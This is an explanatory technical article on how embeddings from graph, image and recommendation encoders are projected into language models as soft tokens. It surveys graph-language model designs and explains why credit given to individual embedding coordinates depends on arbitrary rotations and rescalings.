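# Interpreting numerical embeddings fed into language models

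## Embeddings, tokens and the question of contribution

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model uses to represent an item, such as a word, a paper in a citation network, a patch of an image, or a customer. A language model creates embeddings for the text it receives, but engineers can also insert embeddings from another model alongside the text. This lets the language model process a sentence together with a network or a photograph. People can't read embeddings as they read words, so interpreting one means finding out indirectly what information it carries and how it affected the model's output.

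### From text to a prediction

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the *vocabulary*. Each vocabulary entry has a row of numbers in a table called the *embedding matrix*, and the model first looks up the row for each token. With N entries and d numbers per row, the table has N × d numbers, and training sets all of them. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, gives about 128,000 entries of 8,192 numbers each for Meta's Llama 3 70B and about 262,000 entries of 5,376 numbers each for Google's Gemma 3 27B, so each table holds more than a billion numbers.

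The rows have some structure that people can recognise. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, took pairs of opposites such as "kind" and "cruel", subtracted one vector from the other, and averaged ten such differences to get a direction. They then measured how far 301 words lay along it. Across 28 such scales in Gemma 3 models, the measurements correlated with survey respondents' ratings of the same words at between 0.3 and 0.7. The comparison works because every row belongs to a token and these tokens are words that people can rate, whereas an embedding from another model has no word attached.

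After the lookup, the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, and the running total at a given position and layer is called a *hidden state*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as two additions. An *attention* step brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately.

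For the attention step the model multiplies each hidden state by trained matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Position i then gives position j the weight

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √dₖ)

where dₖ is the length of the queries and keys, and the sum runs over all positions that i may draw on. Suppose three positions have scores (the quantities inside the exponentials) of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and position i receives 0.67v₁ + 0.24v₂ + 0.09v₃, after one more trained multiplication. A real model runs many of these computations side by side in every layer. In models that generate text, a position may draw only on itself and on earlier positions. A vector at the start of a prompt can thus affect everything after it, while nothing later in the prompt can affect its own hidden states.

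At the end, the model multiplies the last position's hidden state by another matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function (the exponentiate-and-divide step in the formula above) turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The layers don't require input vectors to come from the embedding matrix. Vectors from elsewhere must first pass through a *projector*, a small trained component that converts them to the length the language model takes. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method for images, in which the layers process a single sequence of image patch vectors followed by word vectors.

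### Embeddings from other models

The model that makes an outside embedding is the *source encoder*, and what the embedding can contain depends on what that encoder received. Graphs are a clear example. A graph is a set of items (nodes) connected by links (edges), such as papers connected by citations or bank accounts connected by payments. A *node embedding* represents one node.

Some node embeddings come from the links alone. Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, generated short random walks through a graph: start at a node, step to a random neighbour, step again. They treated each walk as a sentence and each node as a word, and trained a vector Φ(v) for every node v to predict the nodes near it. Training minimises

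−log Pr(nodes within w steps of v in the walk | Φ(v))

If a walk visits papers A, B, C and D in that order and w is 1, the vector for B should make A and C probable. Without using any of the papers' text, the method gives similar vectors to two papers with similar neighbourhoods, even if neither cites the other.

A *graph neural network* starts instead from a description of each node, such as a vector computed from a paper's text, and combines it with those of the node's neighbours. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, proposed GraphSAGE, whose simplest version averages the neighbours' vectors. If a paper has the vector (1, 0) and its two neighbours have (0, 1) and (1, 1), the neighbours average to (0.5, 1). GraphSAGE joins this to the paper's own vector, giving (1, 0, 0.5, 1), multiplies the result by a trained matrix, applies a simple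 nonlinear function and rescales the vector to length one. A second round repeats the operation on the updated vectors, so that papers two links away also influence the result. Because GraphSAGE learns a procedure rather than a separate vector for each node, it can embed a paper that appeared after training, whereas DeepWalk would need further training. Its output combines the paper's own text with information from its neighbours, so much of the content of a "graph" embedding of this type may come from the paper's own words.

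Image patches are the other common case. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut a picture into squares, listed the colour values of each square, and multiplied the list by a trained matrix to get a patch embedding. A square of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel gives 768 numbers, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares. The patch embeddings then go through attention layers much like a language model's, which can pass information from any patch to any other. The recipe Krojer and colleagues describe takes its vectors from the output of such an encoder, so the vector at the position of a clock face may also carry information about the tower around it.

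A number typed into a prompt reaches the model differently from the values in these vectors. If someone types "911", the software splits it into tokens like any other text. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models have a single token for each number of up to three digits. Either way, the model looks up the tokens' rows in its own embedding matrix and has to work out the quantity from them, with mixed results. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of integers were and found that the answers blended numerical distance with the number of digit edits needed to turn one integer into the other. By that blended measure, 911 and 211 are more similar than their sizes warrant, because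 they differ by only one digit. The 128 or 1,024 values of a node embedding enter the model's arithmetic directly rather than as digits.

### One paper, its abstract and its citations

The running example is naming the topic of a computer-science paper, a task on which researchers often test these systems. The data come from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of datasets that includes a citation graph of 169,343 papers with 1,166,243 links. Each paper belongs to one of 40 subject areas, which its authors and the moderators of the arXiv preprint server assign by hand. Systems train on papers up to 2017 and are tested on papers from 2019 onwards. Because every node has text, this is a *text-attributed graph*.

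*Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must identify the subject area of a paper, "HarDNN: Feature Map Vulnerability Evaluation in CNNs". That paper is about the reliability of image-recognition networks in safety-critical uses, and its correct label is machine learning. The prompt contains a statement that the model has a graph centred on the paper's node, a list of the 40 subject areas and an instruction to choose the right one. Where the prompt mentions the graph, the software inserts *graph tokens*, which are vectors made from the paper and its neighbours. These vectors go where word embeddings would go but match no word in the vocabulary.

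In that prompt, the model receives the abstract only through the vectors. The running example also includes the abstract as ordinary text, and having both might help. The word "vulnerability" in the title could wrongly suggest the neighbouring category of cryptography and security, and the paper's links in the citation graph might correct that mistake. But the text of the abstract might be enough on its own.

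The same citations could have been written into the prompt as text. *Graph2text or Graph2token* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that describe a graph in readable language from methods that turn it into learned vectors, and credits the readable descriptions with keeping the input interpretable. Anyone can check the sentence "this paper cites eleven papers on neural-network reliability" against the reference list, but no one can tell by looking at the prompt that the software has inserted the vector of the wrong paper, or one that predates half the citations.

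Explaining what an embedding contributed to a model's output matters a good deal when somebody has to justify a decision. In *MbExplainer*, Golgoon, Franks and colleagues (2024) of the American lender Discover Financial Services call explanation vital in healthcare and finance. They note that a lender using graph embeddings in credit decisions needs explanations to produce adverse action reason codes, which state why it turned an applicant down. Their systems feed the embeddings to conventional prediction models, but language models raise the same difficulty. An applicant can dispute "existing debts are too high" but not "the 71st coordinate was 0.4". A doctor weighing a system's reading of a scan needs similar explanations, as does a compliance officer who must defend freezing an account that a system flagged for its pattern of payments.

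### Four questions

"What did the embedding contribute?" can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different experiment.

1. *What information does the embedding hold?* An investigator can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to recover the topic from the vector. The language model need not take part at all.
2. *Does the model draw on that information?* The test is whether its outputs respond, across many inputs, when the information changes.
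3. *How much does this prediction depend on the embedding?* The question concerns a single paper and always implies a comparison with something else in the embedding's place.
4. *How much accuracy would a system built without the embedding lose?* To find out, somebody has to train that other system.

Evidence that a token preserves information or receives attention does not establish how a model uses it. Zhang and colleagues examined six graph-language models and found that graph tokens preserved task-relevant information and received attention in all layers. However, how the models used the tokens varied between models and with the wording of the instruction.

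An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A system sorts 1,000 papers into machine learning and security by the score 3t + g. The abstract's clue, t, is +1 for machine learning, −1 for security, and 0 if the abstract gives no clue. The embedding's clue, g, is +1 or −1. The system chooses machine learning if the score is positive, chooses security if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. The abstract gives a clue for 900 papers, and that clue is always correct. The embedding's clue is correct for 80% of papers, whether or not the abstract gives one. The embedding also encodes the year of publication, which the score ignores.

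| Paper | t | g | Score | Score with g set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | +1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

A probe would recover the topic from the embedding for 80% of the papers and the year for all of them. The system uses the topic information, which shifts every score by one, but never the year. Paper A gets the same answer with or without the embedding. Paper B's answer depends entirely on the embedding, and in paper C the embedding counts against the answer the system gives.

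The full system labels 980 papers correctly: the 900 with clear abstracts and 80 of the other 100. If an engineer then sets g to zero, the system has to guess on those 100 and gets about 950 right overall. A system trained without the embedding might have learned to use fainter hints in the unclear abstracts and labeled 75 of them correctly, or 975 overall. Removing the embedding after training therefore lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, while training without it would lower accuracy by half a point. The example is also easier than real cases because its formula guarantees that g = 0 means "no clue". Real embeddings rarely have a value that is known to mean that.

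*Open Graph Benchmark* compares systems built with and without the citation graph. A small neural network that received only a vector of each paper's text reached 55.5% accuracy on the test papers. The same kind of network reached 70.1% when it also received embeddings from random walks over the citations, and a graph neural network reached 71.7%. Citations therefore added about 15 points. They would probably add less for a language model that reads the abstract, because the text vector in those experiments was only an average of the embeddings of the words in the title and abstract, which discards word order.

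## How embeddings are supplied to a language model

Engineers can give a language model an embedding in four main ways. They can write its coordinates as text in the prompt, replace it with codes added to the model's vocabulary, add layers that take it as input separately from the prompt, or project it into *soft tokens*, vectors that take the place of word embeddings in the input. Graph-language models, which take graph tokens together with text, mostly use projection. The choice determines which parts of the system engineers can train and what investigators can examine afterwards.

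### Typing the coordinates

The simplest method is to paste the embedding into the prompt as text, which requires no changes to the source encoder or the language model. For example, a user might round the 768 numbers of a node embedding to four decimal places and paste in the list. If every digit, sign, decimal point and separator takes one token, a coordinate such as −0.4137 takes eight tokens and the whole list takes more than 5,000, whereas a paper's abstract usually takes a few hundred.

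Every character of such a prompt is readable, but the numbers are hard to interpret because the coordinates have no names and their values depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating a whole collection of embeddings together preserves every distance between them but changes nearly every digit. A language model that has never trained on this encoder's output has had no chance to learn what a value of 0.4 in position 71 corresponds to. The prompt could include a few other embeddings with known labels for comparison, but each would take up 5,000 tokens.

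Writing the graph out in words is a different and much more common practice. *Talk like a Graph* (2023) compared several ways of writing nodes and edges as text and found that the choice significantly affected how well models reasoned about the graph. Perozzi, Fatemi and colleagues object in *Let Your Graph Do the Talking* (2024) that there is often no clear order in which to write a graph down. A written graph also leaves out the embedding, since the prompt lists the citations but nothing that an encoder computed from them.

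### Discrete codes

Recommendation systems often turn an item's embedding into a short sequence of codes called a *semantic ID*. A common method is residual quantisation, which uses several lists of trained vectors, or codebooks. Software finds the entry in the first codebook nearest to the embedding, subtracts it, and looks up what remains in the next codebook:

r₀ = z
cₖ = index of the entry in codebook k nearest to rₖ₋₁
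rₖ = rₖ₋₁ − that entry

Suppose z = (0.9, 0.2) and the first codebook has the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first entry is nearer to z, and subtracting it leaves (−0.1, 0.2). If the second codebook has the entries (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), the first entry is again nearer, and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.1). The language model receives the codes 1 and 1, which together stand for (0.9, 0.1), so the remaining (0, 0.1) is lost.

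Three codebooks of 256 entries each can distinguish up to 16.8 million items with only 768 new vocabulary entries. In a language model that takes vectors of 4,096 numbers, these entries add about 3.1 million numbers to the embedding matrix. Training has to set the codebooks and the new rows of that matrix, and engineers usually also update some of the language model's other weights. The source encoder can stay frozen.

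Codes are fairly easy to investigate. A researcher can list all the items that share a first code and check whether they have something in common, such as all being running shoes. The researcher can also swap one code for another, and the input will still consist of codes that appeared in training, which is harder to arrange with continuous vectors. But a code has no meaning on its own, and the items that share it may have no obvious theme.

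### Cross-attention

In ordinary attention the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. *Cross-attention* takes the queries from the text and the keys and values from outside embeddings, which therefore never occupy a position in the prompt. DeepMind's Flamingo, a 2022 model that produces text about images, has such layers inserted between the layers of an existing language model. Each one has a gate:

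h′ = h + tanh(α) · CrossAttention(h, Z)

Here h is the hidden state at a text position, Z is the set of image vectors and α is a single trained number. A second gate of the same kind controls the feed-forward step that follows. Both gates start at zero, and tanh(0) = 0, so the added layers initially change nothing. Training updates these layers and a component that condenses the image features into a fixed number of vectors, while the image encoder and the original language model stay frozen. Google's User-LLM (2024) uses cross-attention for embeddings of a person's past activity, such as the films they have rated.

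The added layers are large. If text vectors have 4,096 numbers and outside embeddings have 768, the four matrices in one cross-attention step contain about 40 million weights, and a model may have many such steps.

An investigator can read the attention weight from each word to each outside vector in each cross-attention layer, without separating it from the attention among words. In a model like Flamingo, they can also recover the original language model exactly by setting all the gates to zero, while projection has no equivalent setting. Comparing the full model with the original is still an imperfect test of how much the image contributes, because some of the original model's lower accuracy will come from never having trained on the new task.

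### Projection into soft tokens

Zhang and colleagues, from whom the HarDNN example comes, fit six graph-language models into one scheme. An encoder turns the graph into embeddings Z, a projector f turns these into graph tokens T, and the language model receives T together with the text:

T = f(Z)

Suppose a node embedding z has 768 numbers, the language model takes vectors of 4,096, and the designer wants five soft tokens. A linear projector computes each one as

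tₖ = Wₖz + bₖ  for k = 1, …, 5

Each matrix Wₖ has 4,096 × 768 = 3,145,728 weights, and each bₖ has 4,096 numbers. The five pairs have 15,749,120 trained parameters in total, about 0.2% as many as a seven-billion-parameter language model. The soft tokens contain 20,480 numbers, all determined by the 768 numbers in z. Because all five tokens are transformations of the same vector, there may be no good answer to which token holds the citations and which holds the topic.

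Many systems instead use a small two-layer network, which multiplies the embedding by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. With a middle layer of 4,096 numbers and one soft token as output, the network has 19,931,136 trained numbers. If the graph has many nodes, the same network can process each in turn, so this count doesn't grow with the number of tokens.

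The soft tokens enter the prompt through a placeholder. A template might begin "Given a citation graph", continue with the placeholder, and end with the question and the list of subject areas. Software embeds the words on either side as usual and replaces the placeholder with t₁ to t₅. If eight tokens come before the placeholder and 60 after it, the first layer receives 73 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The model then treats all 73 alike. If the graph tokens come before the question, their hidden states can't depend on it, because each position can't draw on later ones.

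**Training on the answer.** The projector starts with random weights and learns from examples with known answers. For an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, T, text)

If the answer is "machine learning", and the model gives the first token a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.9, the loss is 0.51 + 0.11 = 0.62. The loss includes only the answer tokens, not the words of the prompt or the graph tokens.

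The language model can stay frozen throughout. Software computes how the loss would change with a small change in each soft token, working backwards through the frozen layers without altering them, and passes the result on to the projector. For a linear projector the rule is

∂L/∂Wₖ = (∂L/∂tₖ) zᵀ

which adjusts the weights so that this embedding's soft tokens move in the direction that makes the correct answer more probable. Some systems also train part of the language model through *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which adds to a frozen matrix the product of two thin trained ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner width of eight, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million.

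An investigator can print the soft tokens, compare them with each other and measure their distance from word embeddings, but none of this reveals what they contain. Freezing the language model helps the investigator because the model still processes ordinary words exactly as before. With LoRA, the model may also have learned which answers are common in the dataset, and removing the soft tokens doesn't remove that knowledge.

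### Six designs from 2023 and 2024

The most-studied graph-language models share this mechanism but differ in what Z contains and in what other information about the graph the prompt includes.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced LLaGA, which has no graph neural network. A text encoder turns each paper's text into a vector, and a fixed template sets which papers' vectors go in which positions. The template starts with the paper in question, followed by ten of its neighbours sampled at random, and then ten sampled neighbours of each of those. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 positions, or 222 for predicting a link between two papers. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same counts. If a paper has too few neighbours, padding fills the empty positions, as well as the positions reserved for the missing neighbours' own neighbours. A paper with three neighbours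 that each have at least ten neighbours of their own gives 34 real tokens and 77 padding tokens.

Some details of LLaGA's template affect how it can be tested. A padding position has zeros in place of the text vector, but the system attaches a description of the position in the tree before projecting, so the padding token that reaches the language model is generally not zero. A paper can also appear more than once, because it is a neighbour of its own neighbours and can reappear in the second ring. In the example Chen and colleagues draw, the central node takes up four of 13 positions, so deleting its first token would not remove it from the input. Because the sampling is random, a well-connected paper can also get different tokens on another run.

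Training changes only LLaGA's projector. It uses three tasks: classifying nodes, predicting links, and describing the central node in a sentence that names its subject area and repeats its text. In Chen and colleagues' example prompts, the language model receives no title or abstract as text. When they gave the model only the central paper's vector, without neighbours, its accuracy at naming the topic of arXiv papers was 73.9%, compared with 75.9% with the 111-position template. Accuracy at predicting links in PubMed, a network of biomedical papers, was 78.2% with the central paper's vector alone and 92.4% with the template. For naming a topic, LLaGA's graph tokens evidently supply mostly the paper's own text in vector form.

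TEA-GLM, introduced in *LLMs as Zero-shot Graph Learners* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), uses only five tokens. The researchers first train a GraphSAGE encoder without labels. They make two copies of the graph, delete some links and hide some features in each, and train the encoder to give the same node similar vectors in both copies and different nodes different vectors. For a second loss, they compute the *principal components* of the language model's word embeddings, which are the directions along which those embeddings vary most, and measure each node's vector along these directions. This loss trains the encoder so that measurements along the same direction agree across the two copies and differ from measurements along other directions.

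The loss never compares a node with a word, so it is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest when they describe it as mapping the nodes into the language model's semantic space. It makes the encoder use the directions that matter for words, but the vector for a security paper doesn't have to end up near the vector for "security". A linear projector then maps the central node's vector to the five tokens and can move it again. TEA-GLM's encoder produces vectors as long as the language model's own, so with vectors of 4,096 numbers its projector has about 84 million trained numbers, more than five times as many as in the 768-number example. The encoder and the language model stay frozen while the projector trains.

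The TEA-GLM prompt includes the paper's title as text but not its abstract. Wang and colleagues chose to omit the abstract, citing earlier evidence that language models benefit from a graph's structure only when the node's text doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. With HarDNN, the model would receive the title as text and could get other information about the paper only from the five tokens.

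Perozzi and colleagues' GraphToken encoder receives only the structure of a graph, with no text on the nodes. The prompt contains the encoder's output and a question such as "Does this graph contain a cycle?" They trained the encoder, including its final projection layer, on the answers and kept the language model frozen. For comparison, they trained an ordinary soft prompt, a set of vectors that is the same for every graph. With the soft prompt, the language model counted a graph's nodes correctly 5.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% with GraphToken. The gap was much smaller on the cycle question, 83.2% compared with 95.6%, because 82% of the graphs had a cycle and the model could score that well by always answering yes. The node-count result is good evidence that the language model got information about the individual graph from the encoder's output, since the prompt had no other source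 for it.

*G-Retriever* (2024) embeds the question and finds the graph nodes and links most similar to it. It then selects a connected subgraph that covers as many of these as it can at a reasonable size. A graph encoder processes the subgraph, and a projector converts the average of the resulting node vectors into a single graph token. The prompt also lists the subgraph's nodes and links as text. The encoder and projector are trained on the answers, while the language model is either frozen or trained with LoRA.

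According to Zhang and colleagues, InstructGLM projects simple node features, such as counts of the words in a paper, and places the resulting tokens in sentences that state which nodes are connected. It trains the language model with LoRA. GraphGPT's encoder first learns to match graph embeddings with text, and a projector then converts the encoder's output for a central node and a neighbour. Chen and colleagues note that GraphGPT combines the projector's output with text descriptions.

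| System | Source of the embeddings | Graph tokens | Trained on answers | Words about the graph or node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | Text vectors of a paper and sampled neighbours | 111 | Projector | None |
| TEA-GLM | GraphSAGE, trained beforehand | 5 | Projector | Title |
| GraphToken | Graph encoder, structure only | Depends on the task | Encoder and its projecting layer | None |
| G-Retriever | Graph encoder over a retrieved subgraph | 1 | Encoder and projector, optionally LoRA | The whole subgraph |
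| InstructGLM | Simple features such as word counts | One per node mentioned | Projector and LoRA | Links, in sentences |
| GraphGPT | Encoder trained beforehand to match text | For a node and a neighbour | Projector | Text description |

The last column affects what every later test can show. If LLaGA names a paper's topic correctly far more often than a fixed guess would, its graph tokens must differ from paper to paper and the model must respond to the difference, because nothing else in the prompt differs. The same score from G-Retriever would not show this, because the model could have got the topic from the text in its prompt. The running example is closer to G-Retriever in this respect, because its prompt includes the full abstract.

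### Why soft tokens need not resemble words

Training on answers does not specifically favor projectors that translate embeddings into something like words, for example by placing the token for HarDNN near "reliability" or "network". The embedding matrix never appears in the gradient for Wₖ. Two projectors that both give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 have the same loss, even if one puts its soft token next to the row for "learning" and the other puts it in a region with no words. A vocabulary of 32,000 words occupies 32,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the frozen layers will compute an output for any other point in that space.

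Training can require the model to produce more than a label. LLaGA's description task trains the tokens so that the model can reproduce a title from them, and Google's Embedding Language Model trains on prose descriptions of embeddings. These tasks constrain what the model writes from the tokens, but they still don't constrain where the tokens lie in the model's embedding space.

The tokens may not even be specific to the graph. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained G-Retriever on three sets of questions about graphs, with three encoders and two families of language model. The graph tokens of different inputs had cosine similarities of 0.985 to 0.998, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Each token consisted of a part shared across inputs, 22 to 97 times as long as an ordinary word embedding, and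 a part specific to the input that was only 4–12% as long as the shared part.

The encoders had not erased the differences. Before projection the cosines lay between 0.42 and 0.69. G-Retriever's projector computes

t = W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the averaged graph vector and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Inputs of −0.2 and 0.2 come out as 0.45 and 0.55. They started with opposite signs and now mostly share the value 0.5, and W₂ turns those shared halves into a large common vector. In one of the three datasets the tokens already had a cosine of 1.000 before the projector had trained at all, so the design of the projector is part of the cause. Training on answers then did little to undo it.

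Di Francesco and colleagues also fed the same projector a single learned vector that did not depend on any graph. This constant scored 85.6%, 81.4% and 71.3% on the three datasets, while G-Retriever scored 85.6%, 81.4% and 70.3%. The graph token was apparently useful as a fixed prompt that prepares the model for the task. In *G-Retriever*, removing the graph encoder had lowered the score on the third dataset from 70.5% to 54.6%, but that version also dropped the projector and used plain trained vectors instead. The later result suggests that this change, rather than the loss of graph information, could account for the drop.

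Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning*, offer a theoretical account of why answer training neglects the graph. They use mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. With x as the next answer token, G as the model's hidden states for the graph tokens and S as its hidden states for the text so far, they write

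I(x; G | S) = I(x; G) + I(x; S | G) − I(x; S)

The left side represents what the graph adds once the text is known. The first term on the right represents the link between the graph and the answer, and the second concerns the text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that the usual loss mostly improves the second term and improves the first only indirectly.

The equation is correct, but it doesn't establish that claim. It holds for any three variables and says nothing about which term training will raise. It also treats S as a matter of text alone, although graph tokens at the front of the prompt influence the hidden states of the words after them. A simpler inequality explains the neglect better. Writing "text" for the words themselves and H for uncertainty,

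I(x; graph | text) ≤ H(x | text)

so the graph can't remove more uncertainty than the text leaves. In the invented example of 1,000 papers, the abstract settled 900 and left 100 evenly split between two topics, an uncertainty of one bit each. The average over all the papers is 0.1 bits, and that is the most that training could gain from even a perfect graph token. If the projector can reach most of the available improvement by learning one good fixed prompt, there is little pressure on it to do anything else. The same reasoning predicts that leaving the abstract out, as LLaGA and TEA-GLM do, should force more of the burden onto the graph tokens.

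### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Newer graph-language models still project embeddings into soft tokens. They differ from earlier models mostly in how they make the embeddings and what they train on besides answers.

NT-LLM, introduced in *From Anchors to Answers* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024; published at a 2025 conference), replaces the graph neural network with distances. It selects anchor nodes so that most of the graph is close to at least one of them, then describes every node by its number of steps to each anchor. If one paper is one step from the first anchor and four from the second, and another is three steps from the first and one from the second, they are described as (1, 4) and (3, 1). The path between them through the first anchor takes 1 + 3 = 4 steps and the path through the second takes 4 + 1 = 5, so the papers are at most four steps apart. Unlike in most node embeddings,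 each number here has a plain meaning. That meaning is lost in the next stage, when a trained function converts the distances into a vector whose geometry preserves their order. Prompt tuning and LoRA then adapt the language model to this vector.

GOFA, another 2025 system among the six that Zhang and colleagues tested, builds its encoder by alternating graph layers with the layers of a frozen language model that compresses text. A second language model receives the compressed vectors as graph tokens. These vectors thoroughly blend the text and the links, which makes it harder to determine what the links alone contributed.

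RGLM, the 2026 system for which Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed their theory, keeps LLaGA's neighbourhood template and adds a second loss:

L = L_text + L_graph

The first part is the usual loss on the answer. For the second part, a small trained component takes the language model's outputs at the graph-token positions, averages those that belong to the same node, and tries to reconstruct information about the original graph. The loss grows with the reconstruction error, which penalises the model for discarding this information, and LoRA lets the model adjust. However, the loss doesn't require the answer to depend on the information the model keeps.

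Di Francesco and colleagues tried a two-stage remedy. They first trained the encoder without the language model, so that its vector for each example matched a separate embedding of the correct answer and not those of other examples. Where there were too few possible answers to tell examples apart, they used the written graph as the target. They then froze the encoder and trained a new projector, with a smoother function in place of the sigmoid, plus a separate prompt token that was the same for every input. They also tested the method without the prompt token on a dataset where the model decides whether one argument supports or contradicts another. The tokens differed as intended (an average cosine of 0.32), but accuracy fell from 85.6% to 57.8%, not far above guessing. One token apparently couldn't both describe the graph and serve as a fixed prompt. With both tokens, accuracy stayed competitive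 in most settings, though an encoder trained to match answers may pass on a prediction of the answer rather than information about the graph.

Some recent work gives the language model text instead of a vector. *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) trains a component to pick out the relevant nodes and links, writes them into the prompt as text, and trains the language model to answer from that text. This makes the prompt longer and loses whatever the encoder might have computed from the wider graph.

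## Which parts of an embedding can be given credit

An explanation of a prediction divides credit among parts of the input, and an embedding can be divided in several ways, each with its own problem. If the HarDNN prompt contains five soft tokens made from one node embedding of 768 numbers, an investigator could give credit to a single coordinate, a direction in the embedding's space, one soft token, all five tokens as a block, or the papers the source encoder used to make the embedding.

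| Unit | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | The 71st of the 768 numbers | Its value depends on the choice of axes |
| Direction | From the average security paper to the average machine-learning paper | The investigator has to choose it |
| Soft token | The third of five | Other tokens may carry the same information |
| Block of soft tokens | All five | Part of it may be the same for every paper |
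| Source node | One cited paper | The encoder may mix it with other papers |

### Rotating the embedding

Coordinates look like the natural unit because they resemble the columns of a spreadsheet, but a spreadsheet's columns have fixed meanings. Take a linear projector W and leave out its constant term. An engineer could replace every embedding z with Qz, where Q is a rotation, and replace the projector with WQᵀ. Because QᵀQ is the identity matrix,

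(WQᵀ)(Qz) = W(QᵀQ)z = Wz

Every paper's soft tokens are exactly the same as before, so the language model's answers are too. But nearly all the numbers in the embeddings have changed, and so has any credit an investigator assigns to them individually.

Rotating an embedding and its weights together can change the credit each coordinate gets without changing the output. Let z = (1, 1), and let one number in a soft token be the weighted sum of z with weights w = (2, 0). The sum is 2, and the natural credit for each coordinate is its weight times its value, which gives (2, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, the embedding is (0, 1.41) and the weights are (1.41, 1.41). The sum is still 2, but the credits are now (0, 2), so all the credit has moved to the second coordinate. Other angles give the first coordinate anything from −0.41 to 2.41, and the two credits always add up to 2.

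A two-layer projector allows the same rotation because it also starts by multiplying the embedding by a matrix. A statement such as "coordinate 71 contributed 0.4" therefore reflects how someone happened to store the embeddings.

Directions avoid this problem if the investigator defines them by their content. Let u be a vector of length one that points from the average embedding of security papers to the average embedding of machine-learning papers. Its credit is (w·u)(u·z), which doesn't change under a rotation because w, u and z all turn together. If u is (1, 0) in the example, its credit is 2 both before and after the rotation. But someone has to think of the direction first, and the rest of the embedding still has a share of the credit that isn't tied to any named content.

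Statistical models in which the probability of a link between two nodes is the dot product of their vectors have this freedom too. Rotating all the vectors leaves every probability unchanged, so no amount of data on links can determine the axes. According to *A statistical interpretation of spectral embedding* (2017), this is often harmless because the distances between nodes stay the same. But distances can change in graphs that require a product in which some coordinates' terms are subtracted instead of added. For example, with the product x₁y₁ − x₂y₂, a transformation that moves the nodes (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) to (1.25, 0.75) and (1.63, 1.38) preserves all their products, and therefore the link probabilities, but increases the distance between them from 0.5 to 0.73. For such graphs, the paper advises against methods like K-means, which group nodes by distance.

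Retraining also changes what the axes represent. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) points out that an interpretation of one component may no longer hold after the model is retrained, if only because training starts from random values.

### Cosine similarity and rescaling

People often interpret an embedding by its nearest neighbours, usually measured by cosine similarity. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change their cosines, but rescaling individual coordinates can. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommendation models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two vectors. One common training objective penalises only the size of these products, so doubling a coordinate for every item and halving it for every user leaves the objective unchanged.

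Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Doubling the first coordinate and halving the second gives (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), whose cosine is 0.88. If the first coordinate of every user vector is halved and the second doubled, all predictions stay the same. In one special case, Steck and colleagues found a rescaling that also preserves the predictions but gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Another common objective penalises the user vectors and item vectors separately. Its solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change cosines, so its cosines are well defined.

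Rescaling individual coordinates changes the cosine similarity between embeddings but not the credit of each coordinate, because doubling a coordinate and halving its weight gives the same product. Rotation changes the credits but not the cosines. A projector W can compensate for either change, or for any other invertible matrix M applied to the embedding z, since (WM⁻¹)(Mz) = Wz. The soft tokens that a language model receives therefore don't determine the credit of a coordinate or the similarity of two embeddings. If an embedding's neighbours are meaningful, it is because of how the source encoder was trained.

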